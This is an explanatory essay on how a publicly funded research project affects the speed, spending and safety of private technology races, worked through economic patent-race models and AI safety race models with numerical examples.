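# Does a well-funded public research effort speed up or slow down a private technology race?

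## The question and the ways a public project can affect a race

When a public research project enters a field where companies already compete, it adds another competitor, which should speed up the race. But it may also give away what the companies hoped to sell, which should discourage them from racing.

Governments and charities have competed with private companies in technology races many times. The most famous case is the sequencing of human DNA, where the company Celera set out in 1998 to overtake the government-funded Human Genome Project. The law professor Eisenberg and the economist Nelson asked in *Public vs. Proprietary Science* (2002) whether such competition is "stimulating and constructive" or "wasteful and counterproductive".

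Eisenberg and Nelson argue that public money can be worth spending even where patents would attract private money, because it adds to the stock of knowledge that any researcher may use. A patent holder can raise prices, require other scientists to negotiate a licence before they start work and, if the patent is broad, block a rival's line of research. They therefore think the usual advice to governments, to pay only for research that companies will not do, is misleading. Economists who study "mixed oligopoly", markets in which a public firm sells alongside private ones, give another reason for governments to take part. *Mixed oligopoly and public enterprises* explains that a public firm that aims at social welfare can serve as a tool of regulation.

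A technology race is a contest in which several teams pursue the same result and being first brings a large extra reward. This prize may be a patent, a market lead or prestige, and the race is winner-take-all if only the first team to finish gets it. Economists disagree about how much an early lead matters. In many standard models, a team's past work does not improve its chance of making a discovery today. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that no firm can pull ahead in such models, so all of them compete hard until one succeeds. A team that starts late therefore has a fair chance. In other models, progress is certain and the smallest lead is enough to keep rivals out, so a late starter has almost no chance.

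A public effort is a research project that governments or charities pay for and that nobody runs for profit. A mixed race has at least one public effort and at least one profit-seeking firm in it. The public effort may be a parallel project, which runs beside the private rivals and leaves them free to continue, or a consolidated project, which absorbs or replaces the private rivals in its territory. A parallel project adds a team, while a consolidated one usually removes several. Even then some racing can survive, both against rivals abroad and between teams inside the merged project, as the research group Forethought argues in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.)

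### What "speeding up" can mean

People who say that a public project sped up a race may be referring to any of five things: when somebody first has the technology, how much each rival spends, how many rivals there are, how open the teams are, and how much care they take. Openness means how soon and how freely teams release their results, and a rule they share about this is an openness norm. Teams take less care when they cut corners, dropping checks on quality or safety to finish sooner.

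None of these measures reliably indicates another. Spending is an especially poor guide because it only roughly measures how much work gets done. If a public project hires away scientists and drives up salaries, a company may spend more than before and get less research for it. Research can also become more open, and rivals more numerous, without the technology arriving sooner. *AI 2040*, a scenario by a group of forecasters at AI Futures, recommends making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, while holding back AI smarter than humans until 2040. These goals are compatible, whether or not governments could enforce such a plan.

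The date and the rivals' effort can come apart with no plan at all. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modelled a winner-take-all race among identical firms. Each firm makes one investment at the start, and the investment buys a random completion date. A larger investment raises the firm's rate of success, which is its chance of finishing in any short stretch of time, and this rate stays the same however long the firm has already been trying. If the teams work independently, their rates add up, and the average wait for the first success is

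expected wait = 1 / (sum of the teams' rates).

Suppose two companies each have a success rate of 0.10 a year. Their combined rate is 0.20, so the expected wait is five years, and each has an even chance of winning. If a public team joins at the same rate and the companies change nothing, each company's chance of winning falls to one in three, so the last part of its investment no longer pays for itself. If both companies then cut back to 0.08, the combined rate is 0.26 and the expected wait is about 3.8 years. The technology arrives about fourteen months sooner, even though both companies have slowed by a fifth and looking only at their budgets would suggest that the race had slowed down.

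The result depends on how much the companies cut back. If each fell to 0.05, their combined cut would exactly cancel the newcomer's contribution and the wait would again be five years. At 0.04 it would be more than five and a half. Loury showed that identical profit-seeking firms never cut back that much, provided that a small increase by one firm provokes only small cuts by the others. Each firm spends less when there are more firms, but the innovation still always comes earlier on average. This proof doesn't cover a public team that publishes its results, because such a team changes the prize as well as the number of competitors. The result also depends on whether the public team joins the existing firms or replaces one of them. Delbono and Denicolò, in *Regulating Innovative Activity*, compared two private firms with a pair in which one firm is public, and found that the innovation came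 later with the mixed pair but social welfare was higher.

### Six channels

A public project can affect its private rivals in several ways. In *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, David, Hall and Toole (1999) use a simple model in which a firm ranks its possible research projects by expected return and funds them in order until the next one would earn no more than the cost of funding it. Public research changes how much the firm spends by changing the expected returns, the cost of funding, or both. Economists call the effect crowding in when private research spending rises as a result, and crowding out when it falls.

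The table gives the expected direction of each channel taken alone, with everything else held still.

| Channel | Rivals' own research | Date of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| One more entrant | Less per team | Earlier |
| A smaller prize | Less | Later |
| Shared tools and data | More, unless firms wait for free results | Earlier |
| Competition for scarce staff and equipment | Less, even if spending rises | Later |
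| A signal that the goal is attainable | More | Earlier |
| Public purchasing | More | Earlier |

The prize shrinks when a public team releases something close to what the winner meant to sell. It can also shrink before any release. David and colleagues note that a firm without government money may hold back because it expects a government contractor to reach the market first, or because it expects the agency to spread the results to bring in more competitors.

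The same release also helps the companies. Public data create many spillovers, which are benefits of research that go to people other than those who paid for it. According to Eisenberg and Nelson, the free DNA database GenBank limited what the owners of private databases could charge, but it also made those databases more complete, because the owners could copy the public data into their own products. The market for private databases survived. Help also went the other way, as the public genome project relied on sequencing machines that private firms had developed. Spillovers from public research sometimes let a company cut its research budget without falling behind, because it can leave part of the work to the public team.

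However, competition for staff and equipment tends to slow private research, at least for the first few years. A large public programme needs the same specialists as the companies, and their pay rises if they are scarce. David and colleagues cite the economist Austan Goolsbee, who found that American government research spending significantly raised the average wages of scientists and engineers. He suggested that a major part of the money went into higher pay. The damage to private research should be smaller where the public share of the field is small and where new specialists enter it quickly. Public programmes also train people, so the shortage they cause may ease later, but that doesn't help if the race ends first.

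Public support sends a signal to lenders and investors. A government award to a young company can persuade lenders to charge it less for risk, and by extension a state's commitment to a whole field may convince investors that the goal is within reach. Competing governments can draw the same conclusion. Forethought expects that merging American AGI development would prompt China to speed up its own, which would work against any hope of calming the race through a merger.

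Public purchasing is the most concrete of the six. A company that expects the state to buy the finished product has a reason to develop it, and a government research contract often suggests that orders will follow. A research grant usually does not. A non-profit laboratory that is funded by grants and gives its results away may therefore have almost no effect of this kind, while a defence programme may have a large one.

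The channels' effect on how much care rivals take is harder to judge. Rivals who fear losing have a reason to skip safety work, so by that logic another entrant would reduce care and a smaller prize would increase it. Forethought adds that competition can produce races to the top, in which companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible. That depends on customers wanting safer products and being able to recognise them.

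### The missing comparison

Claiming that a public project sped up a race means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the project, known as the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so anyone who makes the claim is relying on an estimate, stated or not. Eisenberg and Nelson, for instance, thought it "probably safe to say" that neither side of the genome race would have achieved as much as quickly without the other. They had good grounds for this estimate, since private investors had repeatedly paid for promising methods that the public sponsors passed over.

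Economic models avoid the difficulty because a theorist can remove the public team and solve the equations again, but the answer then depends on the model's assumptions. In Loury's model, adding a firm always brings the date of the invention forward, while in Delbono and Denicolò's, the public firm delays it.

Case histories describe real events, but each event happened only once, so they cannot show what would have happened without the newcomer. Researchers can compare the outcome with the schedule the teams had announced before the newcomer arrived, but such schedules are poor forecasts. Teams seeking investors have reason to promise early dates, and teams answering to cautious funding agencies have reason to promise late ones. Historians also remember famous races better than ones that fizzled out.

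Statistical estimates of the effect are hard to interpret because governments do not hand out research money at random. If a new laboratory technique makes a field promising, public and private money may both pour in, and a study that finds them rising together will wrongly attribute the private increase to the public money. Timing is also a problem, since firms often do research to qualify for a government contract, and so part of their response comes before the award. David and colleagues surveyed 33 sets of results, 11 of which reported that public money replaced private money, and complained that the researchers had seldom made clear what experiment they had in mind. These studies also have limited relevance to the present question. Most concern government contracts with companies, only a handful look at research by universities or public institutes, and a public laboratory competing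 with companies for the same result differs from both.

The record of AI is the closest in subject, but that race is still going on and has no finishing date yet. Because these four kinds of evidence go wrong for different reasons, a conclusion that several of them support deserves more trust than one that rests on the largest sample or the best story.

### Why the question is live for AI

Calls for a public AI project often cite the Human Genome Project as a precedent, as Coral does in *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence*. Governments have also begun to act. On 2 December 2026, seven European countries and the European Commission launched a laboratory that combines public computing capacity with private investment, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). The laboratory is meant to work on frontier models, the most capable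 kind, and should open in the second quarter of 2027 with more than €1 billion in initial funding, Telecompaper reports in *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

In September 2026 the head of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, and the president of OpenAI said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Even if both claims were premature, a public laboratory that opens in 2027 starts well behind the companies, and economic models differ on whether a late starter can still change a race.

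## Economic models of a race with a public competitor

Economists who study races between companies and public teams usually assume that all competitors start from the same position. They use patent race models, such as Loury's, and typically replace one of two companies with a public team. This change delays the invention in some versions and speeds it up in others. Most of the disagreement between versions comes from a few assumptions.

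### Why companies spend too much

Companies in a winner-take-all race tend to spend more on research than it is worth to society. Suppose two companies in Loury's model each have a success rate of 0.10 a year, the interest rate is 5%, and the invention is worth $1 billion both to the winner and to society. If one company raises its rate to 0.11, the expected value of its prize, discounted for the wait, rises from $400 million to about $423 million, so it will pay up to about $23 million for the improvement. But about $15 million of that comes from its rival, which is now less likely to win. Society gains only about $8 million, from getting the invention slightly sooner.

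Delbono and Denicolò call this a "common pool problem", as when boats fish the same lake and each crew ignores that its catch leaves fewer fish for the others. Both companies pay for the same research, and much of the spending goes toward improving each one's chance of beating the other.

This conclusion depends on strong patents or secrecy. If rivals can easily copy an invention, the inventor gets only part of its value and companies spend too little. *Mixed oligopoly and public enterprises* treats spending too much and spending too little as opposite market failures, either of which could justify a public team. In a survey of research on competition and innovation, the economist Gilbert notes that society's return on research is usually higher than the return to the company that pays for it. This suggests that companies often capture only part of the value, but it doesn't prove that they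 spend too little in any particular race, because the wish to beat a rival pushes them to spend more.

The timing of payment also matters. Loury's firms pay for all their research at the start, whereas Lee and Wilde (1980) assumed that firms pay a running cost until somebody wins. Naseem (2002), in *Essays on Mixed Oligopoly and Agricultural R&D*, points out that under the second assumption each firm spends more when it has more rivals, not less. A faster rival only makes a firm less likely to recover what it paid at the start. When the firm pays as it goes, a faster rival also shortens the time it has to pay and makes it risky to work slowly, while a firm with no rivals could take its time and still collect the prize. Real laboratories have both kinds of cost, since they buy buildings and machines early and pay salaries throughout.

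### Replacing a company with a public team

Delbono and Denicolò assumed running costs, strong patents and a public team that maximises social welfare. Such a team does not mind who wins, and it counts the company's research costs as well as its own. It has no reason to spend money just to take the prize from the company, so it spends less than a second company would. The remaining company then faces less competition and spends less too. Society gains from the resulting delay because two competing companies would spend too much on finishing sooner.

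The delay can be very short. Naseem drew graphs of this model for an invention worth 100 a year forever and an interest rate of 10%. A team that spends x a year has a success rate of x/(1 + x). With these numbers, two companies would each spend about 22 a year, although it would be best for society if each spent about 7. If a public team replaces one of them, it spends about 7, while the other company still spends almost 22. Total spending falls by about a third, nearly all of it because the public team spends less than the company it replaces, but the expected wait grows by only 4%. The delay is short because extra money adds very little speed at this level, and it would be longer in a field where more money still brings much faster progress.

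Delbono and Denicolò also assumed that the prize is the same for both teams, so the company's profit has to equal the invention's whole value to society. This would be true of a monopolist that could charge each customer the most they would pay, as Naseem explains, but few companies can do that.

Poyago-Theotoky (1998) made the opposite assumption about patents in *Research-and-Development Competition in a Mixed Duopoly under Uncertainty and Easy Imitation*. In this model the loser can copy the invention and benefit as much as the winner, so each company would like the other to do the work. The public team spends more than the company, and the company spends less than it would against another company because it can wait for a free result. The public team spends more than would be best for society, and the company spends less. Society may end up better or worse off than with two companies.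 According to Naseem, it is better off when the prize is small and worse off when it is large.

Naseem showed that these two models are the ends of a scale, measured by a, the share of the prize that the company gets if the public team wins. Delbono and Denicolò set a at 0 and Poyago-Theotoky set it at 1. When the public team becomes more active, the company works harder if a is low, because it fears being overtaken, and cuts back if a is high. With the numbers above, the company switches from racing to waiting only when a reaches 0.89, or 89% of the prize. This threshold depends on the numbers chosen and would be higher with a lower interest rate, but it suggests that a public team could share much of its invention without making companies stop racing.

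Some companies can't copy an invention without doing their own research. Naseem also modelled this case and found, with some further assumptions, that easier copying makes the company spend more on research, because it needs its own experts to understand what the public team has made.

Ishibashi and Matsumura (2006), in *R&D competition between public and private sectors*, studied a race in which the teams also choose how large an innovation to aim for. According to *Mixed oligopoly and public enterprises*, their public institute aims for a smaller innovation and spends more on research than would be best for society. In Delbono and Denicolò's model, by contrast, all teams pursue the same invention. Ishibashi and Matsumura's result complicates any claim about speed, because a smaller innovation may arrive early without being what the companies were racing for.

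A public team trying to help society could still spend too much, because it controls only its own plans. Its best response to what the company is doing may be something that a planner in charge of both teams would never choose.

### A worked example

Bontems and Vercammen (2006), in *Public regulation of R&D racings*, modeled an R&D race with both a desire to beat a rival and benefits that the winner can't capture. They labeled the paper a very preliminary draft and didn't write its conclusion, but the equations are short enough to check by hand.

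Their race has no calendar. Each team makes one attempt, and its effort is the probability that this attempt succeeds. If both teams succeed, a coin toss decides which of them gets the patent. Doubling a team's effort quadruples its cost. Let x be a company's effort, y its rival's effort and f the private prize relative to the cost of research. The company's best choice is

x = f(1 − y/2).

Now suppose that the rival is a public team, and let g be the invention's value to society divided by the private prize. If this value is the same whoever wins, the public team's best choice is

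y = gf(1 − x).

The company subtracts only half of its rival's effort, because a coin toss decides the winner when both succeed. The public team subtracts all of its rival's effort, because a second success adds nothing for society. This makes the public team try less hard than a company would. But the public team also counts the benefits that no company can collect, g, and if g is large enough, it tries harder than a company would.

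With f = 0.4, two companies each choose an effort of 1/3. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (2/3)², or 0.556. The table compares this with other line-ups. The rows with three teams use an extension of the model in which each successful team has an equal chance of getting the patent.

| Teams | g | Effort of each company | Effort of public team | Chance of invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
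| One company | any | 0.400 | none | 0.400 |
| Two companies | any | 0.333 | none | 0.556 |
| One company, one public team | 1 | 0.348 | 0.261 | 0.518 |
| One company, one public team | 1.25 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.556 |
| One company, one public team | 2 | 0.286 | 0.571 | 0.694 |
| Two companies, one public team | 1 | 0.308 | 0.192 | 0.613 |
| Two companies, one public team | 2 | 0.276 | 0.419 | 0.696 |

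Replacing a company with a public team makes the invention less likely when g = 1 and more likely when g = 2. The effect changes sign at g = 2/(2 − f), which is 1.25 here. Against a rival with an effort of 1/3, a company values success at 5/6 of the private prize, while a public team values it at 2/3 of the social value. These amounts are equal when the social value is 1.25 times the prize, so the public team then behaves exactly like the company it replaced. At this point two companies also make the effort a planner would want, because their wish to beat each other makes up for the benefits they ignore. When g is lower, two companies try too hard and a public team tries less than the company it replaces; when g is higher, the reverse is true.

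A larger prize relative to cost makes the race more wasteful and raises the turning point. When f = 0.8, for example, the public team makes the invention more likely only if g is above 1.67.

Even ordinary monopoly pricing can be enough to pass the turning point. A monopolist that charges everyone the same price, with a straight-line demand curve and constant unit costs, collects half of the invention's potential value as profit. If it wins the race, society gets 1.5 times the private prize, and the rest is lost because some customers are priced out. If the public team wins and supplies the invention at cost, society gets twice the prize. Bontems and Vercammen's full model allows for this difference. With f = 0.4, the public team's effort is 0.605, the company's is 0.279, and the chance of an invention is 0.715. The delay in Delbono and Denicolò's model may therefore not occur in markets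 where companies charge normal monopoly prices.

The table also shows that a public team's effect can depend on whether it replaces a company or joins the existing ones. When g = 1, replacing one of two companies lowers the chance of an invention from 0.556 to 0.518, but adding a public team while keeping both companies raises it to 0.613. As in Loury's model, the companies cut back, but by less than the public team adds. When g = 2, keeping the second company makes little difference, because the public team does less when another company is doing the work. These figures ignore the fixed cost of running a third laboratory, but they suggest that Delbono and Denicolò's result is a poor guide to a parallel project, which leaves its private rivals in place.

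#### Why the company tries harder here

In the example with g = 1, the company increases its effort from 0.333 to 0.348 when a public team replaces its rival. In Delbono and Denicolò's model it would spend less. The results differ because teams in Bontems and Vercammen's model have only one attempt, which they pay for in advance. A weaker rival makes the company's success more likely to be profitable, so the company tries harder. In Delbono and Denicolò's model the race continues until somebody wins, and a company with a slower rival can save money each month by working more slowly.

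A government trying to slow a race would therefore want to know how companies fund their research. Companies that commit most of the money in advance may do more research when a public team holds back, while those that can adjust their spending from month to month are more likely to slow down too.

#### Taxes and subsidies as an alternative

Bontems and Vercammen found that society does better with one company and one public team than with two unregulated companies, except at the turning point, where the two are equally good. With f = 0.4, the gain is small, about 1.4% when g = 1 and 5.3% when g = 2. The work is also divided badly between the public team and the company. When g = 2, a planner would set both teams' effort at 0.444, which would give a 0.691 chance of an invention, almost the same as before, at a slightly lower cost. The public team's effort of 0.571 is too high by this standard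 because the team is making up for the company's low effort.

A government could avoid this problem by leaving the race to two companies and changing the size of the prize. In the example, the best result would come from a tax of about 17% on the prize when g = 1 and a subsidy of about 43% when g = 2. The government would need to know both f and g to set the rate, but a public team would need the same information to choose its effort well.

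The case for a public team is stronger if monopoly prices would keep people from using the invention. A research subsidy makes the invention more likely but doesn't lower its price. A public team can also make the invention more likely, and if it wins, it can supply the invention cheaply. Bontems and Vercammen found that the public team tries especially hard when monopoly pricing would do a lot of damage.

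### When several teams can succeed

Economists have other models for the many technologies that have no single winner. In a model by Nett, a public firm tries to produce as much as it can without making a loss. Its private competitor does more research than the public firm because it needs lower costs to survive this competition. Bárcena-Ruiz extended this model with a public firm that cares about consumers' gains and firms' profits, and found that the public firm could then innovate more than the private one, according to *Cournot vs. Bertrand in mixed markets with R&D* (Basak and Wang, 2019).

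Basak and Wang studied research that lowers production costs and found that the public firm invests more than the private one. They say the private firm "simply free-rides" on the public firm's investment, but a better explanation is that the public firm produces more, so a lower cost per unit saves it more money. Free-riding can't be the main reason, because when the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, the public firm invests about 40% more even if the two products are unrelated and the private firm has nothing to free-ride on.

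The public team's goal therefore matters as much as the size of the prize. The patent-race results above all assume that the team wants to maximise social welfare and doesn't care about getting the credit. A public laboratory that wanted the prestige of being first would behave more like another company. In Bontems and Vercammen's example, if it valued winning as much as a company does, it would choose the same effort of 1/3 whatever the value of g.

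### What economists have left out

In most of these models, a public team's results can help its rivals only after the race is over. A real public team may publish data or methods every week, and its rivals can use them during the race. Naseem modelled something like this by letting the public team's research lower the company's costs during the race. The company then does more research when the public team is more active, and more still when a larger share of the public work leaks out. However, the public work leaks automatically in this model, so the public team can't decide when to publish, and none of the company's work leaks back.

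Naseem built another model, with genomics in mind, where research done during the race also lowers the winner's costs afterwards. Working harder then increases the prize as well as the chance of winning it, so all the teams do more research than they would for a fixed prize. If a public team wins, it licenses its invention to the company after the race, so the model is of little use for studying the effects of sharing results earlier.

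These models also leave out politics. The public team can spend whatever its goal requires, and Bontems and Vercammen's government sets its tax or subsidy once, before the race begins. Real legislatures can change their minds during the race. If a company promises to finish sooner and for less money, they may cut the public team's budget as wasteful or raise it to avoid losing. Other countries may also start their own projects. *Mixed oligopoly and public enterprises* covers models in which each public firm serves its own country, but these are mostly about trade and production.

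These patent-race models leave out safety, which is their most serious omission for dangerous technologies. Teams can go faster only by spending more, not by skipping checks, and the invention is worth the same however carelessly they made it. The only benefit of a slower race is therefore the money it saves. If teams in a hurry also cause accidents, a public team that slows the race does more good than these models suggest, and one that speeds it up may do harm. Measuring that harm would require a model in which teams choose how careful to be.

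## Models of how much safety racing teams give up

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race to build very powerful AI in which teams can get ahead by skipping precautions. They assumed that the first team to succeed would gain so much that every team would be tempted to rush. Several later models of dangerous technology races build on theirs.

### Why a small lead is dangerous

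Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, every team suffers the resulting disaster.

A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins as long as the win is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

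Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead of the next team by D. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − D, so its chance of a safe victory would be just under s − D. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − D,

which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader takes as much care as it can without provoking the follower, so

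leader's safety = lead / follower's enmity,

with a maximum of 1. The leader's own enmity isn't in the formula. A leader that would happily see a rival succeed still has to cut corners, because otherwise a less careful team wins.

This is the safest of several stable outcomes. A follower that took even less care than it needed to could lead the leader to cut its own safety further, and neither team would then gain by changing its choice. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) removes this ambiguity by adding luck to a race between two states. Its model has only one stable outcome, which approaches the one given by the formula above as the role of luck shrinks to zero.

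### Adding a public team

Armstrong and colleagues gave all teams the same enmity and mentioned unequal enmity only as a possible refinement. Their model is simple to extend in this way when capabilities are known. Each follower sets its own limit on the leader's safety, and the leader has to stay within the lowest limit. The table shows a leader that is 0.6 ahead of a fully hostile company, before and after a public team enters 0.2 behind the leader.

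| Public team's enmity | Limit set by the company | Limit set by the public team | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public team | 0.6 | none | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

A fully hostile public team doubles the chance of disaster from 40% to 80%, while one with an enmity of 0.25 leaves it at 40%. The less hostile team could win by dropping its safety level to just under 0.4, but winning that way would be worth just under 0.4 to it, and letting the leader win is worth 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. Its presence doesn't make the race safer, because the existing rival still limits how safe the leader can be. In this example, a public team does harm only if its enmity is above one third.

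The model does not measure time, but if a higher score means finishing sooner, the hostile public team speeds up the race. It raises the leader's score by 0.4, entirely by leading it to drop precautions.

A public team that only wanted to maximise social welfare, as public teams do in most patent-race models, would have low enmity if a company's victory served the public almost as well as its own. A government that feared a private monopoly, or a laboratory that wanted the prestige of being first, would have higher enmity.

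A public team that leads a fully hostile company by 0.2 can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, however good its intentions. It can be more careful if it promises to share the invention, because the company then loses less by being beaten. If the company would still get 75% of the prize after a public victory, its enmity e towards the public team is 0.25 and the leader's safety rises to 0.8. Naseem called this share a, which equals 1 − e.

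Publishing results during the race can lower the leader's safety. If public research helps the hostile company narrow the gap from 0.6 to 0.3, the leader's safety falls to 0.3, even if the public team never competes. A consolidated project can widen the gap. If the leader absorbed a hostile team that was 0.2 behind, its safety would return to 0.6, or higher if the merged team was more capable.

### More teams and more information

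Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average chance of disaster when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. The table applies their formulas to fully hostile teams with μ = 2.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
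| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer together. The leader's average advantage is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. Information about how close the teams are also makes the race more dangerous, because teams that know they are close know that a small cut in safety could decide it.

Neither result always holds. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take big risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. Adding teams can therefore make the race slightly safer when skill matters enough. Making capabilities public can also reduce the risk when enmity and μ are both low. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

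Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the effect of information also depends on how much luck affects who wins. They measure how much a lead matters with a number m, called decisiveness. If two teams are level and one cuts its safety by 0.2, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% when m is 1, to 77% when m is 6 and to 98% when m is 20. In their main example, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. Below that, weak teams mostly learn from public information that they are too far behind to gain much by cutting safety. A public team that reports its progress openly might therefore make a race safer in its early years, when nobody knows which methods will work, and more dangerous near the end.

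The historical evidence offered for this is weak. American physicists did stop publishing their work on nuclear fission as a bomb began to look feasible, but a world war had also begun.

In a version of the model where the losing team can also cause a disaster, both teams take less care, because each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. A public team could then add to the danger even if it had no chance of winning.

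### When teams can wait

In the models so far, each team chooses its safety level once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), states can wait until they have learned to use a technology more safely. A state that is behind usually waits, but one that is very hostile and fairly capable takes the risk of using an unsafe version, because waiting would probably mean losing. If that state catches up, it can be more patient, and the shared risk falls.

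Public research that helps a hostile laggard catch up would therefore reduce the danger in this model and increase it in the original one. This difference, which matters for openness, depends largely on whether time alone makes teams safer. If researchers need months of testing to find a system's faults, a team with a fair chance of winning has a reason to wait for the results. If they already know which precautions are needed and only have to decide whether to take them, a close rival makes taking them harder.

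A public team could also share its results only with those who accept certain conditions. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, studied deals in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a deal can last without outside enforcement, but the leader must withhold results from those who refuse, so a team that publishes everything can't offer one.

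In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. When they are level, they both pause unless their technology is too far beyond what safety research can handle, in which case they race. Faster safety research makes pausing easier to sustain, but the firms may still race when safety research moves almost as fast as development. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make restraint harder. The paper divides the reasons for racing into impatience, disregard for harm to others and the wish to win. A public team may care less about winning and more about harm to others, but it can be as impatient as any company if it expects the technology to save lives.

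Secrecy is thus safest in the original model, where firms choose only once and can't reward a rival for slowing down. It is harmful in this model because firms that keep watching each other can offer that reward. Real laboratories also choose repeatedly, so the original result on information is a poor argument for keeping a public project secret.

Racing may not be in the winner's interest. Supporters of racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) replies that racing also raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner, and that each side can influence whether the other races. If winning alone is worth less than mutual restraint, each side should hold back as long as it expects the other to. In that case, a government could set off a race by starting a large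 public project, if the other side took the project as an attempt to win.

### Money, entry and rules

A government can also change a race by subsidising one team's computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled teams that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. In their model, if improving performance makes safety much harder, a small subsidy to one of two equal teams increases the chance of disaster. A very large subsidy reduces that chance almost to zero, because the other team can no longer compete and the subsidised team can spend its cheap computing power on safety.

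A modest public laboratory may therefore be worse for safety than either a huge one or none at all. The lead formula gives the same pattern, because a hostile team does the most damage when it is close behind the leader, and the leader can take every precaution only when it is far enough ahead. However, the result for large subsidies depends on the prize being fixed. If the favoured team also gained from finishing sooner, it might spend the subsidy on speed.

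Subsidising the more careful team isn't always better for safety. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising the team that thinks safety is harder to achieve usually helps if the two teams' views differ a lot, but often does harm if they differ only slightly. If one team is more careful because it would lose more from a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the other team, since the careful one would cut fewer corners anyway. They checked these claims by solving the model for many combinations of parameter values, but did not prove them.

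Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, asked which teams would enter the race. In their model, a team that cares only about winning spends until it expects only to break even. For example, it might spend 60% of the prize's value for a 60% chance of success, which keeps weaker teams out. A team that wanted the most profit might spend only 20% for a 40% chance, which leaves room for rivals. A strong public team determined to win could therefore have fewer competitors than an equally strong company.

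They recommend taxing unsafe AI and having governments buy AI research, which they say would "boil down to the nationalization of AGI". They also suggest a second prize for lesser results, which would make teams invest more. But the teams in their model don't choose a safety level, so they rely largely on Armstrong and colleagues to argue that these policies would make AI safer. The tax would also require a government to measure how dangerous an AI is.

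*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) separates the question of whether society is better off if teams are careful from the question of whether careful teams survive when teams copy whoever is doing best. Rules are useful where society would benefit from care but competition rewards carelessness. If the benefits of speed outweigh the risks, the same rules just delay the technology. A follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), notes that whether care or speed is better for society depends on how long the race will last.

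### Do people behave this way?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a race online in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely, move one and a half steps and earn more. The race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who got furthest won 100 points, and tied players won 50 each. A winner who had played unsafely in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group. The risk was proportionally smaller for winners who had played fewer unsafe rounds.

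The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. The rules may explain why. If both players play safely for nine rounds, each can expect 59 points. If one of them instead plays a single unsafe round, that player wins with only a 10% risk, even in the 90% group, and their expected score rises to about 99. The result therefore doesn't show that people ignore danger.

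The odds that a player made an unsafe choice were almost twice as high if the opponent had just made one. The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. Players who were behind tended to take more risks, but the tendency was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. For players who had just played unsafely against a safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against treating the patterns as cause and effect.

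The experiment also left out the shared disaster that makes these races a public problem, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Every race had exactly two players with the same goals, so we can infer little from it about a public team. AI models are no substitute for human players, because they behaved more extremely than people did when they played the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026).

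### Does safety always cost speed?

All the results from the original model depend on safety slowing a team down. In that model, each unit of safety costs one unit of score. If it costs k units instead, the same reasoning gives

leader's safety = lead / (k × follower's enmity).

Halving k, the amount by which full safety sets a team back, doubles the leader's safety, up to the maximum of 1. If a fully hostile team is 0.2 behind, the leader's safety is 0.2 when k is 1, 0.4 when k is 0.5, and 1 when k is 0.2 or less. When k is 0, teams have no reason to give up any safety.

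In Jensen and colleagues' model, a number θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. In one of their examples, a team that doubles all its computing power improves its odds of avoiding disaster by about 41% if θ is 0, but worsens them by about 29% if θ is 2. They suggest that θ could be negative in markets where only safe products perform well, such as the market for self-driving cars. But a buyer can judge a car's safety record more easily than the chance that a new AI system will cause a disaster nobody has seen before.

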